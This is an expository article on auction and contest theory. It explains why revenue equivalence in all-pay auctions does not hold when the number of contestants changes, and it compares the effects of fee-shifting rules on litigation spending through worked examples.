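# Total effort in contests with many participants, and why revenue equivalence does not carry over when their number changes

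## What revenue equivalence says and what it holds fixed

A contest is a competition in which participants spend effort or money to win a prize, and the losers do not get back what they spent. Baranski and Goel (2024), in *Contest Design with a Finite Type-Space*, give firms' investments in innovation, sports tournaments and the pursuit of political power as examples. In an ordinary auction, only the winner pays. Economists analyse both with the same tools, the best known of which is the revenue equivalence theorem. It gives conditions under which different rules of sale raise the same revenue on average. The theorem compares these rules for a fixed number of participants, so it does not imply that the total stays the same when a participant joins or leaves.

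Suppose a city has a single licence for a riverside café, and two firms want it. Each firm knows what the licence is worth to itself. The other firm and the city know only that this value is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $100,000, and that one firm's value carries no information about the other's. Game theorists call this a case of private values, and they call each firm's value its type. The city could collect sealed bids and sell the licence to the higher bidder, or it could let the firms lobby and give the licence to whichever spends more on its campaign. If they lobby, both firms pay, including the one that doesn't get the licence. A contest like this, in which the highest effort always wins and all participants bear their own costs, is an all-pay auction. The firms are its contestants and the city is its organiser.

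Nobody collects the lobbying money as revenue. Klemperer (2000), in *Why Every Economist Should Learn Some Auction Theory*, considers the same point for lawsuits, where the money goes to lawyers, and calls it irrelevant to the result. The result concerns the expected sum of what the contestants spend. That sum is the total effort of the contest, and it corresponds to an auctioneer's revenue as long as a unit of effort costs one unit of money. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the organiser wants the effort. The designer in Baranski and Goel's model wants as much of it as possible, while a city might regard every dollar of lobbying as waste.

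### The theorem

William Vickrey worked out special cases of revenue equivalence in 1961. In 1981, Riley and Samuelson's *Optimal Auctions* and Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* reached the general result by separate routes. Myerson's version is the more general. Myerson mainly asked which auction earns a seller the most, and derived revenue equivalence as a corollary. The corollary is that the seller's expected gain depends only on the allocation rule and the payoff each bidder would expect if his value were the lowest possible.

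An allocation rule is a function that gives each contestant's probability of winning for every combination of types. The organiser sees campaign spending, not types. But in equilibrium each type has a plan for how much to spend, so a rule that chooses winners based on spending, combined with those plans, gives an allocation rule. Myerson calls the general form of this the revelation principle. Once the allocation rule and the lowest types' payoffs are fixed, the other details of the format, such as whether losers pay too, do not affect expected total spending.

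*A Survey of Auction Theory* (Klemperer, 2004) gives a version that is easier to apply. Suppose "a given number" of risk-neutral buyers each have a private signal drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Then all auctions yield the same expected revenue if they always award the object to the buyer with the highest signal and leave a buyer with the lowest possible signal no expected gain. The survey includes all-pay auctions in this group and gives lobbying as an example. So the city can expect the two firms to spend as much on lobbying as they would have paid for the licence.

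### Why win probabilities determine payments

The proof in Klemperer's survey needs only one idea, which is that no type may gain by copying another. Write P(v) for the win probability of a contestant of type v, averaged over the possible types of the rivals. Write m(v) for what this contestant expects to pay and S(v) for the payoff it expects overall. A risk-neutral contestant has

S(v) = v·P(v) − m(v).

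Now let a contestant of type v behave exactly as a contestant of type w would. It wins as often as w does and pays what w pays. The only difference is that each win is worth v to it where it would have been worth w, so its payoff is S(w) + (v − w)·P(w). In equilibrium this must not beat what v gets by following its own plan:

S(v) ≥ S(w) + (v − w)·P(w).

Apply the inequality to two neighbouring types, v and v + d, once in each direction. The higher type must not gain by copying the lower, nor the lower by copying the higher. Together the two requirements give

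P(v) ≤ [S(v + d) − S(v)] / d ≤ P(v + d).

In the café licence example with two firms, a firm that values the licence at 60 (thousand dollars) wins 60 per cent of the time, and one that values it at 61 wins 61 per cent of the time. Raising the value from 60 to 61 must then raise the expected payoff by at least 0.60 and at most 0.61. If the payoff rose by less than 0.60, a firm with value 61 would do better to act as if its value were 60. If it rose by more than 0.61, a firm with value 60 would do better to act as if its value were 61.

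As d shrinks, the two bounds close on each other, and the slope of the payoff at v equals P(v). Payoff rises with type at a rate equal to the win probability. Adding up these increases from the lowest type, v₀, gives

S(v) = S(v₀) + ∫ P(x) dx, with x running from v₀ to v.

Subtract this from v·P(v), the expected value of what the contestant wins, and its expected payment remains:

m(v) = v·P(v) − ∫ P(x) dx − S(v₀).

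The right-hand side of this payment identity contains the win probabilities and the lowest type's payoff, but not bids, effort or the rule for who pays. Two formats with the same win probabilities and lowest-type payoff therefore yield the same expected payment from every type, and so the same expected total.

In the café example P(v) is v/100 and a firm with value 0 expects to gain nothing, so the identity reduces to m(v) = v²/200. A firm with value 60 therefore expects to pay 18. If the firms lobby, it spends 18 for certain. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, it bids 30 and wins 60 per cent of the time. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, it bids its full 60 and pays 30 on average when it wins. Averaging m(v) over all values gives 16⅔ per firm and 33⅓ for the two together. If values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the total is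 one third, the figure that *Revenue Variance Minimization* (2024) gives for all three formats. The theorem equates only average revenue, and the same paper plots how widely revenue varies around that average. The first-price auction can never bring in more than 50, because each firm bids half its value, while the second-price auction can bring in nearly 100.

### The conditions

The equality of totals rests on five conditions:

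- Contestants are risk neutral, so they care about their average gain and not about its spread.
- Types are private, and independent of one another.
- The formats under comparison have the same allocation rule.
- The lowest type of each contestant expects the same payoff in each format.
- Payments enter payoffs linearly: each further dollar lowers the payoff by exactly one dollar.

Risk aversion breaks revenue equivalence because it changes bids in some auction formats but not others. As Klemperer explains, a bidder in a second-price auction still does best to bid her value, however risk-averse she is. In a first-price auction, a slightly higher bid raises her chance of winning but reduces her gain if she wins. A risk-averse bidder is more willing to accept that trade, so she bids more, and first-price auctions raise more revenue than second-price ones.

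Independence matters more than it seems to. Myerson shows this with two bidders who each value an object at either 10 or 100, and whose values match two times in three. The seller sells the object to a bidder who reports the highest value, at that value. Anyone who reports 10 must also take a side bet, in which he pays 30 if the other bidder reports 100 and receives 15 if the other reports 10. An honest low bidder breaks even on the bet on average. A high bidder who pretends to be low loses 15 on average, because his rival is probably high too, and this cancels what he could have gained by buying cheaply. The seller collects 70 on average, the full expected value of the object to whoever values it most. Both types end with an expected payoff of zero, so payoff no longer rises with type. With independent types no such bet is possible, because a bidder's own value does not affect the odds he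 assigns to his rival's. It matters less that values be strictly private. Klemperer notes that the theorem extends to prizes whose worth depends on everyone's information, provided the pieces of information are independent.

The condition on the allocation rule can fail even when the participants stay the same. If one firm's value comes from a weaker distribution than its rival's, the weaker firm bids closer to its value in a first-price auction, so it sometimes wins even though the rival values the licence more. This never happens in a second-price auction, so the two formats have different allocation rules. Klemperer reports that the first-price auction often, though not always, earns more.

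An organiser can also change the rule on purpose. Myerson finds that a seller facing values spread evenly from 0 to 100 should refuse any price below 50. The city can do the equivalent by ignoring any campaign that costs less than 25 thousand dollars, which is the most a firm with value 50 would spend for a one-in-two chance of winning. Firms with lower values stay out, so the licence sometimes goes to no one. By the payment identity, total effort rises from 33⅓ to 41⅔. The increase comes entirely from the change in who wins, since there are still two firms and the lowest type's payoff is still zero.

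The lowest type's payoff sets the starting level for all other types' payoffs. If the city gave each firm $5,000 for taking part, both firms would lobby as before, every type would be $5,000 better off, and total net payments would fall by $10,000.

Linearity is the condition that fits contests least well, because effort often gets harder as one does more of it. The identity then still applies to the expected total cost of effort, but it no longer determines how much effort contestants supply, since two formats with the same total cost can produce different amounts of effort. Tight budgets also break linearity, because a contestant cannot pay more than its limit. According to Klemperer, first-price auctions then earn more than second-price ones, and formats that charge the losers can earn more still.

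### Types that come in steps

The proof also relies on a continuous range of types, because it bounds the slope of the payoff by comparing types that can be as close as one likes. With finitely many types, neighbouring types stay some distance apart, and the bounds need not meet. In a counterexample from Klemperer, two bidders each value an object at 0 or 1 with equal chances. The seller offers it to both at a price a. If only one accepts, that bidder buys it. If both accept, a lottery decides who buys it, and if neither does, a lottery decides who gets it free. For any a between 0 and 2/3, high types accept and win three quarters of the time, while low types win a quarter of the time and have an expected payoff of zero. The allocation rule and the lowest type's payoff are the same for all these prices, but expected revenue is 3a/4, which ranges from just above 0 to just under 1/2.

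Several recent papers work out how much of the identity still holds. *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* (2018) confirms that it fails for some mechanisms with discrete types but holds for any mechanism that might maximise revenue (in the example, the one with a price of 2/3). *Deterministic Refund Mechanisms* (2025) derives a discrete counterpart for sales with refunds, where the buyer is one of finitely many equally likely types. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (2025) restates the theorem for type spaces without gaps. If two pricing rules for the same allocation both make honesty optimal, a participant's payments under the two rules differ by an amount that depends only on the other participants' types.

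The most useful of these results for contests is Baranski and Goel's. In their model, contestants of the same type randomise their effort over an interval, and the intervals of successive types lie end to end, so a more able contestant always exerts more effort than a less able one. This structure removes the slack in the example of two bidders with values of 0 and 1. The low type exerts no effort, and the high type exerts a random amount between 0 and 1/2. Total effort is 1/4 on average, which is also the expected revenue of a second-price auction between the same bidders. As the types get closer together, each interval shrinks towards the single effort level in the continuous model. A finite set of types is therefore an exception to the theorem, but a mild one for all-pay auctions.

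### Two formats, or two numbers of contestants

All the comparisons so far have kept the same two contestants and changed the rules. One can also keep the rules and change the number of contestants, for example by asking whether three firms lobbying for the licence would spend more in total than two. The theorem covers only the first kind of comparison. The two kinds are easy to confuse because "the highest type wins" describes the lobbying contest with either two or three firms.

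"The highest type wins" describes a different allocation rule for each number of contestants. Myerson begins with n bidders and defines the allocation rule on all combinations of their n values. For two firms, the rule maps two values to two win probabilities, and for three firms, it maps three values to three. The revenue equivalence theorem compares formats that share the same rule, and therefore the same number of contestants. A firm with value 60 has to beat one rival in a two-firm contest and two in a three-firm contest, so its chance of winning drops from 0.60 to 0.36, and the payment identity gives it a different expected payment.

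The two-firm contest can be treated as a three-firm contest in which the third firm can never win. The two allocation rules then have the same domain, but they are still different. If the third firm values the licence at 90 and the others value it at 60 and 40, the third firm wins in the three-firm contest but not in the two-firm one. The theorem's condition that the allocation rules be the same therefore fails whether or not the contests are given the same domain. A total that changes with the number of contestants is thus not a counterexample to revenue equivalence, and neither was the higher total under a minimum campaign budget.

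The theorem also doesn't determine whether revenue rises or falls as bidders join. Klemperer and Jeremy Bulow proved in 1996 that, with private values and under a regularity condition on their distribution, a plain ascending auction with one extra bidder earns more than any auction a seller could realistically run without that bidder. Klemperer's survey covers this result and also gives an example in which adding bidders lowers revenue. Three bidders each know one of three independent signals between 0 and 1, and the object is worth the highest signal to all of them. A seller who deals with only one bidder can get 8/12, because even a bidder with the worst signal would pay the expected maximum of the other two. Selling to two bidders yields at most 7/12, and selling to all three yields at most 6/12. Because the signals are independent, revenue equivalence holds among the standard formats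 at each number of bidders, yet the total still falls as bidders join.

The payment identity holds for any number of contestants, but the win probabilities in it change with that number. Riley and Samuelson used it this way to derive a formula for expected revenue in which the number of buyers appears twice. It appears as a multiplier because more buyers pay, and in an exponent because each buyer wins less often.

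## An all-pay auction with two, three and ten contestants

When values are spread evenly, Riley and Samuelson's formula is short enough to work out by hand. Suppose n firms, rather than two, lobby for the café licence under the same rules. Their values lie between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $100,000.

### The effort of each type

Assume that all firms follow the same plan and that a firm with a higher value spends more. A firm of type v then wins if all n − 1 rivals have lower values. Each rival does so with probability v, so the win probability is

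P(v) = vⁿ⁻¹.

A firm with value 0 never wins and spends nothing, so its payoff is zero. The payment identity gives

m(v) = v·vⁿ⁻¹ − ∫ xⁿ⁻¹ dx = vⁿ − vⁿ/n = ((n − 1)/n)·vⁿ.

In an all-pay auction a firm pays the same whether it wins or loses, so its expected payment is its effort. A firm of type v spends v²/2 against one rival, 2v³/3 against two and 9v¹⁰/10 against nine. Klemperer (1999), in *Auction Theory*, derives the effort for any continuous distribution of values in the same way, replacing v in the win probability with the chance that a rival has a lower value.

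The identity gives the only efforts that fit such an equilibrium, but one still has to check that no firm gains by departing from them. If a firm of type v spends what a type w would spend, its expected payoff is

v·wⁿ⁻¹ − ((n − 1)/n)·wⁿ.

The derivative with respect to w is (n − 1)·wⁿ⁻²·(v − w). This is positive when w is below v and negative when w is above it, so the payoff peaks at w = v. A contestant also gains nothing by spending more than the highest type does, because the highest type's effort already wins for certain.

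Klemperer also explains the formula without integrals. Each firm's effort equals its probability of winning times the average value of its highest-value rival when it wins. When a firm with value v wins, its rivals' values are spread evenly between 0 and v, and the highest of them averages (n − 1)/n times v. A firm with value 0.6 and two rivals wins 36 per cent of the time. When it wins, its highest-value rival has an average value of 0.4, so it spends 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.144, or $14,400.

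### The total

The average of vⁿ over all types is 1/(n + 1), so each firm spends (n − 1)/(n(n + 1)) on average. Multiplying by n gives the total effort:

(n − 1)/(n + 1).

*Auction Theory* (Krishna, 2009) gives the same two expressions for every standard auction with uniform values. The total is also the expected second-highest value. The n independent values divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the second-highest value lies two gaps below 1.

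In thousands of dollars, the figures for the café licence are:

| | 2 firms | 3 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with value 60: chance of winning | 60% | 36% | 1% |
| Firm with value 60: effort | 18.0 | 14.4 | 0.5 |
| Firm with value 90: chance of winning | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Firm with value 90: effort | 40.5 | 48.6 | 31.4 |
| Average effort per firm | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.2 |
| Total effort | 33.3 | 50.0 | 81.8 |

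The totals are 1/3, 1/2 and 9/11 of the highest possible value. First-price and second-price auctions give the same figures. A second-price auction raises the second-highest value, which averages (n − 1)/(n + 1). In a first-price auction, a firm of type v bids (n − 1)/n times v, and the winner's value averages n/(n + 1), so average revenue is again (n − 1)/(n + 1). Revenue equivalence therefore holds within each column of the table, but the totals differ between columns.

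This agreement in revenue requires bidders' values to be independent, but not uniformly distributed. In *Open vs. Sealed*, Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026) simulated five auction formats for the right to profit from ordering transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, where a few opportunities are worth far more than the rest. With independent private values, all five formats raised the same revenue. When a common factor made the bidders' values move together, the all-pay auction raised the least. With five bidders and a moderate common factor, it raised 41 per cent less than a first-price auction.

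### What the third contestant does

A third firm lowers every type's win probability from v to v², except at the two ends of the range. It changes effort from v²/2 to 2v³/3, and the two are equal at v = 3/4. Types below 3/4 spend less when the third firm joins, and types above it spend more.

A firm's effort depends on how much a little more spending would raise its chance of winning, as well as on how likely it is to win. Suppose a firm spends as much as a type x + d instead of a type x. Against one rival, this raises its chance of winning by d, whatever x is. Against two rivals, the chance rises by about 2x·d, because the firm could overtake either rival but wins the licence only if the other is also below x. For low types the other rival is usually ahead, so a little more effort achieves almost nothing, while for high types the other is usually behind, so overtaking either rival usually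 wins the licence.

Effort must rise with type at a rate equal to these gains multiplied by the value of the licence. This rate is x with one rival and 2x² with two. Effort therefore rises more slowly with three firms than with two when x is below 1/2, and faster when x is above 1/2. The three-firm schedule is lower by at most 1/24, at x = 1/2, and the two schedules meet again at x = 3/4.

Hopkins and Kornienko (2007), in *Cross and Double Cross*, find the same split when rivals become stronger instead of more numerous. In all-pay auctions, bidders with low values bid less and those with high values bid more. The two cases are closely related because a contestant only has to beat its best rival. The better of two uniform rivals has a value below x with probability x², so facing two ordinary rivals is equivalent to facing one strong one. In first-price auctions, Hopkins and Kornienko find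 that all types bid more, as in the uniform example, where the bid rises from v/2 to 2v/3. A firm that pays only when it wins has no reason to give up when its chances get worse. Field evidence in *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, suggests a similar split in contests. In 755 software contests, they report that most participants responded negatively to added rivals and the most skilled responded positively.

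With uniform values, three quarters of the types cut their effort when a third firm joins, and one quarter raise theirs. These changes cancel exactly, so a firm spends 1/6 on average in both contests. Total effort rises from 2/6 to 3/6, an increase equal to the newcomer's average effort. The changes cancel only in the step from two firms to three. A fourth firm lowers average effort to 3/20, although the total still rises, to 3/5.

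The crossing point also rises with the number of contestants. Between n and n + 1 contestants it lies at 1 − 1/n², which is 3/4 for the third entrant, 8/9 for the fourth and 15/16 for the fifth. A firm with value 0.9 therefore spends more when a third firm joins and again when a fourth does, but spends less when a fifth joins and with each one after that. Every type below the top eventually reduces its effort as more rivals join. With ten firms, types above 0.9 supply 69 per cent of total effort, compared with 27 per cent when there are two.

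The contestants together keep less as their number grows. The winner's value averages n/(n + 1), and subtracting total effort leaves the group 1/(n + 1), which is 1/3 with two contestants and 1/11 with ten. Each contestant, whatever its value, spends a fraction (n − 1)/n of the value it expects to win. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, derive the same fraction for tournaments in which people take costly actions to prove their ability, if abilities are uniform and the cost of an action is inversely proportional to ability. They also show that expected total cost approaches the full value of the prize as the number of contestants grows, a limit economists call full dissipation.

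### Why the total rises

Total effort rises by half when a third firm joins, even though most types spend less. One can also calculate this total from who wins, without using individual efforts.

Suppose the organiser could give one type v a slightly better chance of winning, say by one percentage point. That type would pay up to v for each unit of extra chance. But any higher type could copy type v, so every higher type must end up with a payoff one percentage point higher too, and it will pay that much less. With uniform values, a share 1 − v of contestants have higher types. The net effect on total effort is therefore proportional to

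v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1.

This is the marginal value of type v. Klemperer calls it marginal revenue because a monopolist calculates the same quantity. A seller who offers a single buyer a price of v sells with probability q = 1 − v and earns q(1 − q) on average. The derivative of these average earnings with respect to q is 1 − 2q, or 2v − 1.

Marginal value is negative for types below 1/2. Giving them a chance of winning reduces the effort of higher types by more than the lower types add. This is why total effort rose when the city ignored campaigns below $25,000, which kept out firms with values under 50.

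Klemperer shows that under the conditions of revenue equivalence, expected revenue from a standard auction equals the expected marginal revenue of the winner. For the lobbying contest this means that total effort is the average of 2v − 1 over winners. The highest of n uniform values averages n/(n + 1), so the total is

2n/(n + 1) − 1 = (n − 1)/(n + 1),

as before. The number of contestants doesn't appear in 2v − 1. It affects the total only by changing the winner's value, which averages 2/3 with two firms, 3/4 with three and 10/11 with ten.

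When a third firm joins the first two, two thirds of the time it doesn't have the highest value, so the same firm wins as before and the winner's marginal value is unchanged. In the remaining third of cases, the third firm wins with an average value of 3/4, and the firm it displaces has an average value of 1/2. The winner's value therefore rises by 1/4 on average, and its marginal value rises by twice as much, 1/2. One third of 1/2 is 1/6, which equals the increase in total effort.

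The same calculation illustrates Bulow and Klemperer's 1996 theorem that a seller gains more from one extra bidder than from any realistic refinement of the rules. With two firms, the best minimum budget raises the total from 33⅓ to 41⅔, whereas adding a third firm with no minimum raises it to 50.

### A rival who cannot win, and a draw

If the number of contestants affects the total only through who wins, then adding a contestant without changing who wins should not change the total. Suppose the city announces that it will disregard anything a third firm spends. The third firm cannot win, so it spends nothing. The other two each win with probability v, as before, and spend v²/2. There are now three participants, and the total is still 1/3.

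Most weak rivals have some chance of winning, and total effort then depends on how weak they are. *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions* (Ding, 2026) shows how to calculate each bidder's effort when two bidders' values come from different distributions. Suppose one firm's value still runs from 0 to 100 but the other's runs only from 0 to 50. Ding's method gives a total effort of 21⅔, down from 33⅓ when the two were equally strong.

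The licence no longer always goes to the firm that values it most. For example, a strong firm with value 60 spends about 15.5, while a weak firm with value 45 spends 24.3 and wins. The formula for the second-highest value therefore does not apply either. A second-price auction between these two firms would raise about 20.8.

Ding proves that weakening one of two equal bidders always lowers expected revenue, and that strengthening one slightly can raise or lower it. Strengthening a bidder raises values, which increases revenue, but it also makes the bidders unequal, which reduces it. Weakening a bidder lowers values and makes the bidders unequal, so both effects reduce revenue. There are two bidders in every case, so the number of participants can't predict total effort unless the participants are alike.

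A different test keeps all three firms equally strong but lets only two compete. The city draws the two at random and tells them they are in before they lobby. Each then has one rival and spends v²/2, while the third firm spends nothing. Total spending again averages 1/3, even though three firms wanted the licence. The winner is now the higher-value firm of a random two, so its value averages 2/3 and its marginal value averages 1/3.

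Revenue equivalence applies to variations on this contest that keep the same three participants and the same allocation rule. Suppose the city holds the draw after the firms have spent their money, so each firm lobbies without knowing whether its effort will count. A firm of type v wins with probability 2v/3, since it gets through the draw with probability 2/3 and then beats its rival with probability v. The payment identity gives an effort of v²/3, which averages 1/9 per firm. The expected total for the three firms is therefore 1/3, the same as when the draw comes first, although the amount each firm spends is different.

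Ke, Kubitz and Liu (2026), in *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry*, study a similar restriction in second-price auctions, where a seller caps the number of bidders and chooses among the interested ones at random. As the cost of entering goes to zero, the revenue lost by admitting n of N bidders approaches

(N − 1)/(N + 1) − (n − 1)/(n + 1),

for private signals between 0 and 1. With N = 3 and n = 2 this is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, the same amount that the city loses in effort by holding the draw. In the laboratory, Ke and colleagues also found that the random cap brought in less than open entry when entry costs were low.

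This comparison works only if the draw is random. If the city admitted the two highest-ranked firms instead, each would learn something about its rival from being admitted. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) analyses that case.

### The same effort with different numbers of rivals

One can also reverse the test by changing the number of contestants while holding every type's win probability fixed. A construction in Frankel and Kartik's paper on signalling does this. In a signalling model, a person takes a costly action, such as studying for a degree, to convince observers of her ability. She has no rivals, but her reward rises with the ability they attribute to her. Frankel and Kartik show that she faces the same problem as a bidder in an all-pay auction, with the reward in place of the win probability.

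The auction can have any number of bidders, as long as the distribution of values changes to match. Let x(v) be the reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and choose any number N of at least two. If each bidder's value is below v with probability

G(v) = x(v)^(1/(N − 1)),

then a bidder of type v beats all N − 1 rivals with probability x(v). The payment identity depends on N only through this win probability, so each type's effort is the same for every N.

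Suppose a bidder with value v wins with probability x(v) = v. With two bidders, this requires G(v) = v, the uniform case, and the bidder spends v²/2. With three, it requires G(v) = √v, because the chance of beating both rivals is then √v × √v = v. The bidder again spends v²/2. A bidder with value 0.6 therefore wins 60 per cent of the time and spends 0.18 in either contest. Someone who knew only that bidder's win probability and effort couldn't tell whether it had one rival or two.

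Each type exerts the same effort in both contests, but total effort differs because it also depends on the number of contestants and how often each type occurs. With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, average effort is 1/6 and the total is 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. With three bidders and G(v) = √v, low values are more common. The average value falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and average effort falls to 1/10, so the total is 3 × 1/10 = 3/10.

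Marginal value gives the same answer, though its formula depends on the distribution. A type's marginal value is its value minus the ratio of the share of contestants with higher types to the density of contestants at that type. For G(v) = √v, this is 3v − 2√v. The highest of three values drawn from G averages 0.6 and its square root averages 0.75, so the winner's marginal value averages 3(0.6) − 2(0.75) = 0.3.

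In this family of contests, total effort falls as the number of contestants rises. With N contestants it is N/(4N − 2), which is 1/3 for two contestants and about 0.26 for ten, and approaches 1/4 as N increases. With ordinary uniform values, total effort instead rises towards 1 as N increases.

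## Lawsuits under different rules about who pays the lawyers

A lawsuit over a single asset usually has two sides whatever the rule about legal fees, so revenue equivalence can be used to compare different rules. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, while in most other Western countries the loser also pays some of the winner's costs. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (2000), in *Comparative Analysis of Litigation Systems*, model a trial as an all-pay auction to compare legal spending under different rules. Klemperer rederives their main results from the revenue equivalence theorem.

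Suppose two firms claim the same patent. As with the café licence, their values are private and spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $100,000. The firms decide at the same time how much to spend on lawyers, and the one that spends more wins. In Baye and colleagues' model, it wins because the court awards the asset to whoever presents the better case, and spending improves both sides' cases in the same way.

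### The American rule and Quayle's proposal

Under the American rule, this lawsuit is the same contest as the one between two firms for the café licence. A firm of type v spends v²/2, and total spending averages 1/3.

In 1991 the President's Council on Competitiveness, chaired by Vice President Dan Quayle, proposed that the loser reimburse the winner's legal fees, up to the amount the loser had spent on its own. In this model the winner always spends more than the loser, so the loser pays its own costs twice, once to its lawyers and once to the winner. The council expected this doubling to reduce spending. But Klemperer points out that the rule also makes winning worth more, because the winner collects the loser's payment.

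These two effects cancel exactly. The firm with the higher value still spends more and wins, so the allocation rule is the same as under the American rule. A firm with value 0 spends nothing, so it owes nothing when it loses. By the payment identity, a firm of type v therefore still expects to pay v²/2 in total. This amount now includes transfers between the firms, but these sum to zero across the two firms. Their combined payments therefore equal the lawyers' income, which still averages 1/3.

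Individual firms do change what they spend. With uniform values, Baye and colleagues' general formula gives

(v² − v³/3) / (2 − v)².

A firm with value 0.6 cuts its spending from 0.180 to 0.147. It loses 40 per cent of the time. Averaged over all cases, it pays its opponents 0.059 when it loses and receives 0.026 when it wins. This net payment of 0.033 brings its expected total back to 0.180. Firms with values above about 0.78 spend more than under the American rule, because they usually win and collect from their opponents, and so seldom pay double.

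Klemperer argues that Quayle's rule would not even discourage people from suing, because each type of litigant would win as often as before and expect to pay as much.

Baye and colleagues also consider a rule under which the winner pays both sides' lawyers, the opposite of full reimbursement by the loser. They call it the Marshall system, after the American secretary of state who organised aid to Europe. Each firm then spends v/3, and the total is again 1/3. A firm with value 0 always loses and pays nothing, so its payoff is still zero.

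### When the loser pays part of the winner's costs

Now suppose that the loser pays its own lawyers plus a fraction a of the winner's costs. The firm with the higher value still wins, but a firm with value 0 no longer breaks even, because it spends nothing, loses, and owes a share of what its opponent spent. Under Quayle's rule a firm could avoid any transfer by spending nothing, but here the transfer depends on the other side's spending.

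Let L be a firm's average spending on lawyers. The lowest type expects a payoff of −aL, and the payment identity adds the same loss to every type's expected payment:

m(v) = v²/2 + aL.

The average of v²/2 is 1/6, so the average payment is 1/6 + aL. Transfers cancel between the firms, so the average payment must also equal L. Hence L = 1/6 + aL, and total spending is

2L = (1/3) / (1 − a).

If the loser pays half the winner's costs, the total is 2/3, twice as much as under the American rule. In thousands of dollars, the four rules compare as follows:

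| | American rule | Quayle's rule | Winner pays both sides | Loser pays half of winner's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by a firm with value 30 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| Spending by a firm with value 60 | 18.0 | 14.7 | 20.0 | 29.4 |
| Spending by a firm with value 90 | 40.5 | 46.9 | 30.0 | 93.7 |
| Total spending | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Payoff of a firm with value 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −16.7 |

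Under the last rule, a firm with value 90 spends more on lawyers than the patent is worth to it. It can afford to, because it wins nine times in ten and then recovers half its costs. Katz (1998), in *Indemnity of Legal Fees*, explains that such rules raise spending because they both add legal costs to what is at stake and make each extra hour of a lawyer's time cheaper for a party that expects to win.

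Total spending grows without limit as a approaches 1, the pure British rule. It already reaches full dissipation at a = 1/2, where the two firms together spend 2/3 fighting over the patent, exactly what it is worth on average to the firm that wins it.

The formula also works for negative a, when the winner compensates the loser. If the winner must pay the loser as much as it spent on its own lawyers, a = −1 and total spending falls to 1/6. Klemperer calls this a "reverse-Quayle" rule and finds that such rules perform best in the model. They make spending more expensive and winning less valuable, but they also reward people for suing or being sued. A firm with no use for the patent would expect to gain about $8,300 from the case.

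### Who still goes to court

The total of 2/3 applies when both firms fight every case. With a = 1/2, a firm of type v has an expected payoff of v²/2 − 1/6, which is negative when v is below about 0.58. Many of these firms would rather give up the patent than contest it.

Suppose each firm can concede at no cost before anyone hires a lawyer. If one firm concedes, the other gets the patent for nothing, and if both do, neither gets it. Firms with values below some cutoff c then concede. A firm at the cutoff must be indifferent between conceding and fighting. If it fights, its rival concedes with probability c, and the firm gains a patent worth c. Otherwise it faces a rival that values the patent more, loses, and pays half of that rival's costs.

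When both firms contest, their values lie between c and 1, and the lower of the two averages (1 + 2c)/3. That would be total spending at trial under the American rule, and making the loser pay half the winner's costs doubles it, as before. Each firm therefore spends (1 + 2c)/3 on average, and the cutoff satisfies

c² = (1 − c)(1 + 2c)/6,

which gives c ≈ 0.42. Both firms contest the patent in about 33 per cent of disputes, only one does in 49 per cent, and neither does in 18 per cent. A trial now costs about $123,000 in lawyers' fees, because only firms with high values fight. Since two disputes in three never reach trial, average spending per dispute is about $41,000. This is well below the $67,000 that the firms would spend if neither could concede, but still above the $33,000 under the American rule.

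The difference from the American rule now comes from the allocation rule, because the patent sometimes goes to no one, as the café licence did under a minimum campaign budget. The theorem's condition on the lowest type's payoff holds again, since every type that concedes, including the lowest, has a payoff of zero.

Baye and colleagues describe a similar trade-off without calculating a cutoff. In their model, rules that reduce spending per trial also raise the expected payoff from litigation, so they should lead to more trials. Baye and colleagues don't recommend the rule with the cheapest trials, since the extra cases could cancel the saving.

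### Evidence from Florida

Klemperer cites Hughes and Snyder's *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (1995) as evidence that the American rule leads to more trials than the British one. Baye and colleagues cite the same article for the opposite finding, probably by mistake, since they present it as support for their prediction of more trials under the American rule. The article's main results concern how often plaintiffs won at trial, how much juries awarded them and how large settlements were.

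Its data come from Florida, which made losers pay winners' reasonable legal fees in medical malpractice cases between 1980 and 1985. The same two economists had studied trial rates in a 1990 article, which Katz summarises. Under the loser-pays rule, plaintiffs dropped significantly more claims early, but the remaining claims were more likely to go to trial. The dropped claims would have been especially likely to reach trial, so on balance litigation became less frequent. This supports Klemperer's reading. Defendants also spent more per case, and total spending rose even though there were fewer cases.

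The patent model has no settlement talks, so it can't explain why the remaining claims were more likely to go to trial. Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, describe an older model that can. Suppose a plaintiff thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of winning $100,000, the defendant puts her chance at 50 per cent, and a trial would cost each side $12,000. Under the American rule, their estimates of the expected award differ by $20,000, which is less than the $24,000 they would save by settling, so they can reach a deal. If the loser pays all costs, they also disagree about who will pay that $24,000, so the gap between their estimates grows to $24,800 and they go to trial.

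The average judgment in Florida rose from $25,190 under the American rule to $69,390 under the loser-pays rule. Hughes and Snyder think that plaintiffs with weak claims stayed away. They acknowledge that higher legal costs may instead have driven out claims for small sums, which is closer to what happens in the patent model.

Either explanation makes the two sets of cases hard to compare, because the rule changed which cases settled and which went to trial. Helland and Yoon re-examined Florida's records for claims closed between 1976 and 1989, and calculated the largest and smallest effects the rule could have had under extreme assumptions about this selection. The median award at trial and the average settlement still rose, but they found no clear difference in defendants' legal costs. The formula most directly predicts higher spending per case, and the evidence for that is weaker than the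 evidence for higher awards.

### How far spending decides a case

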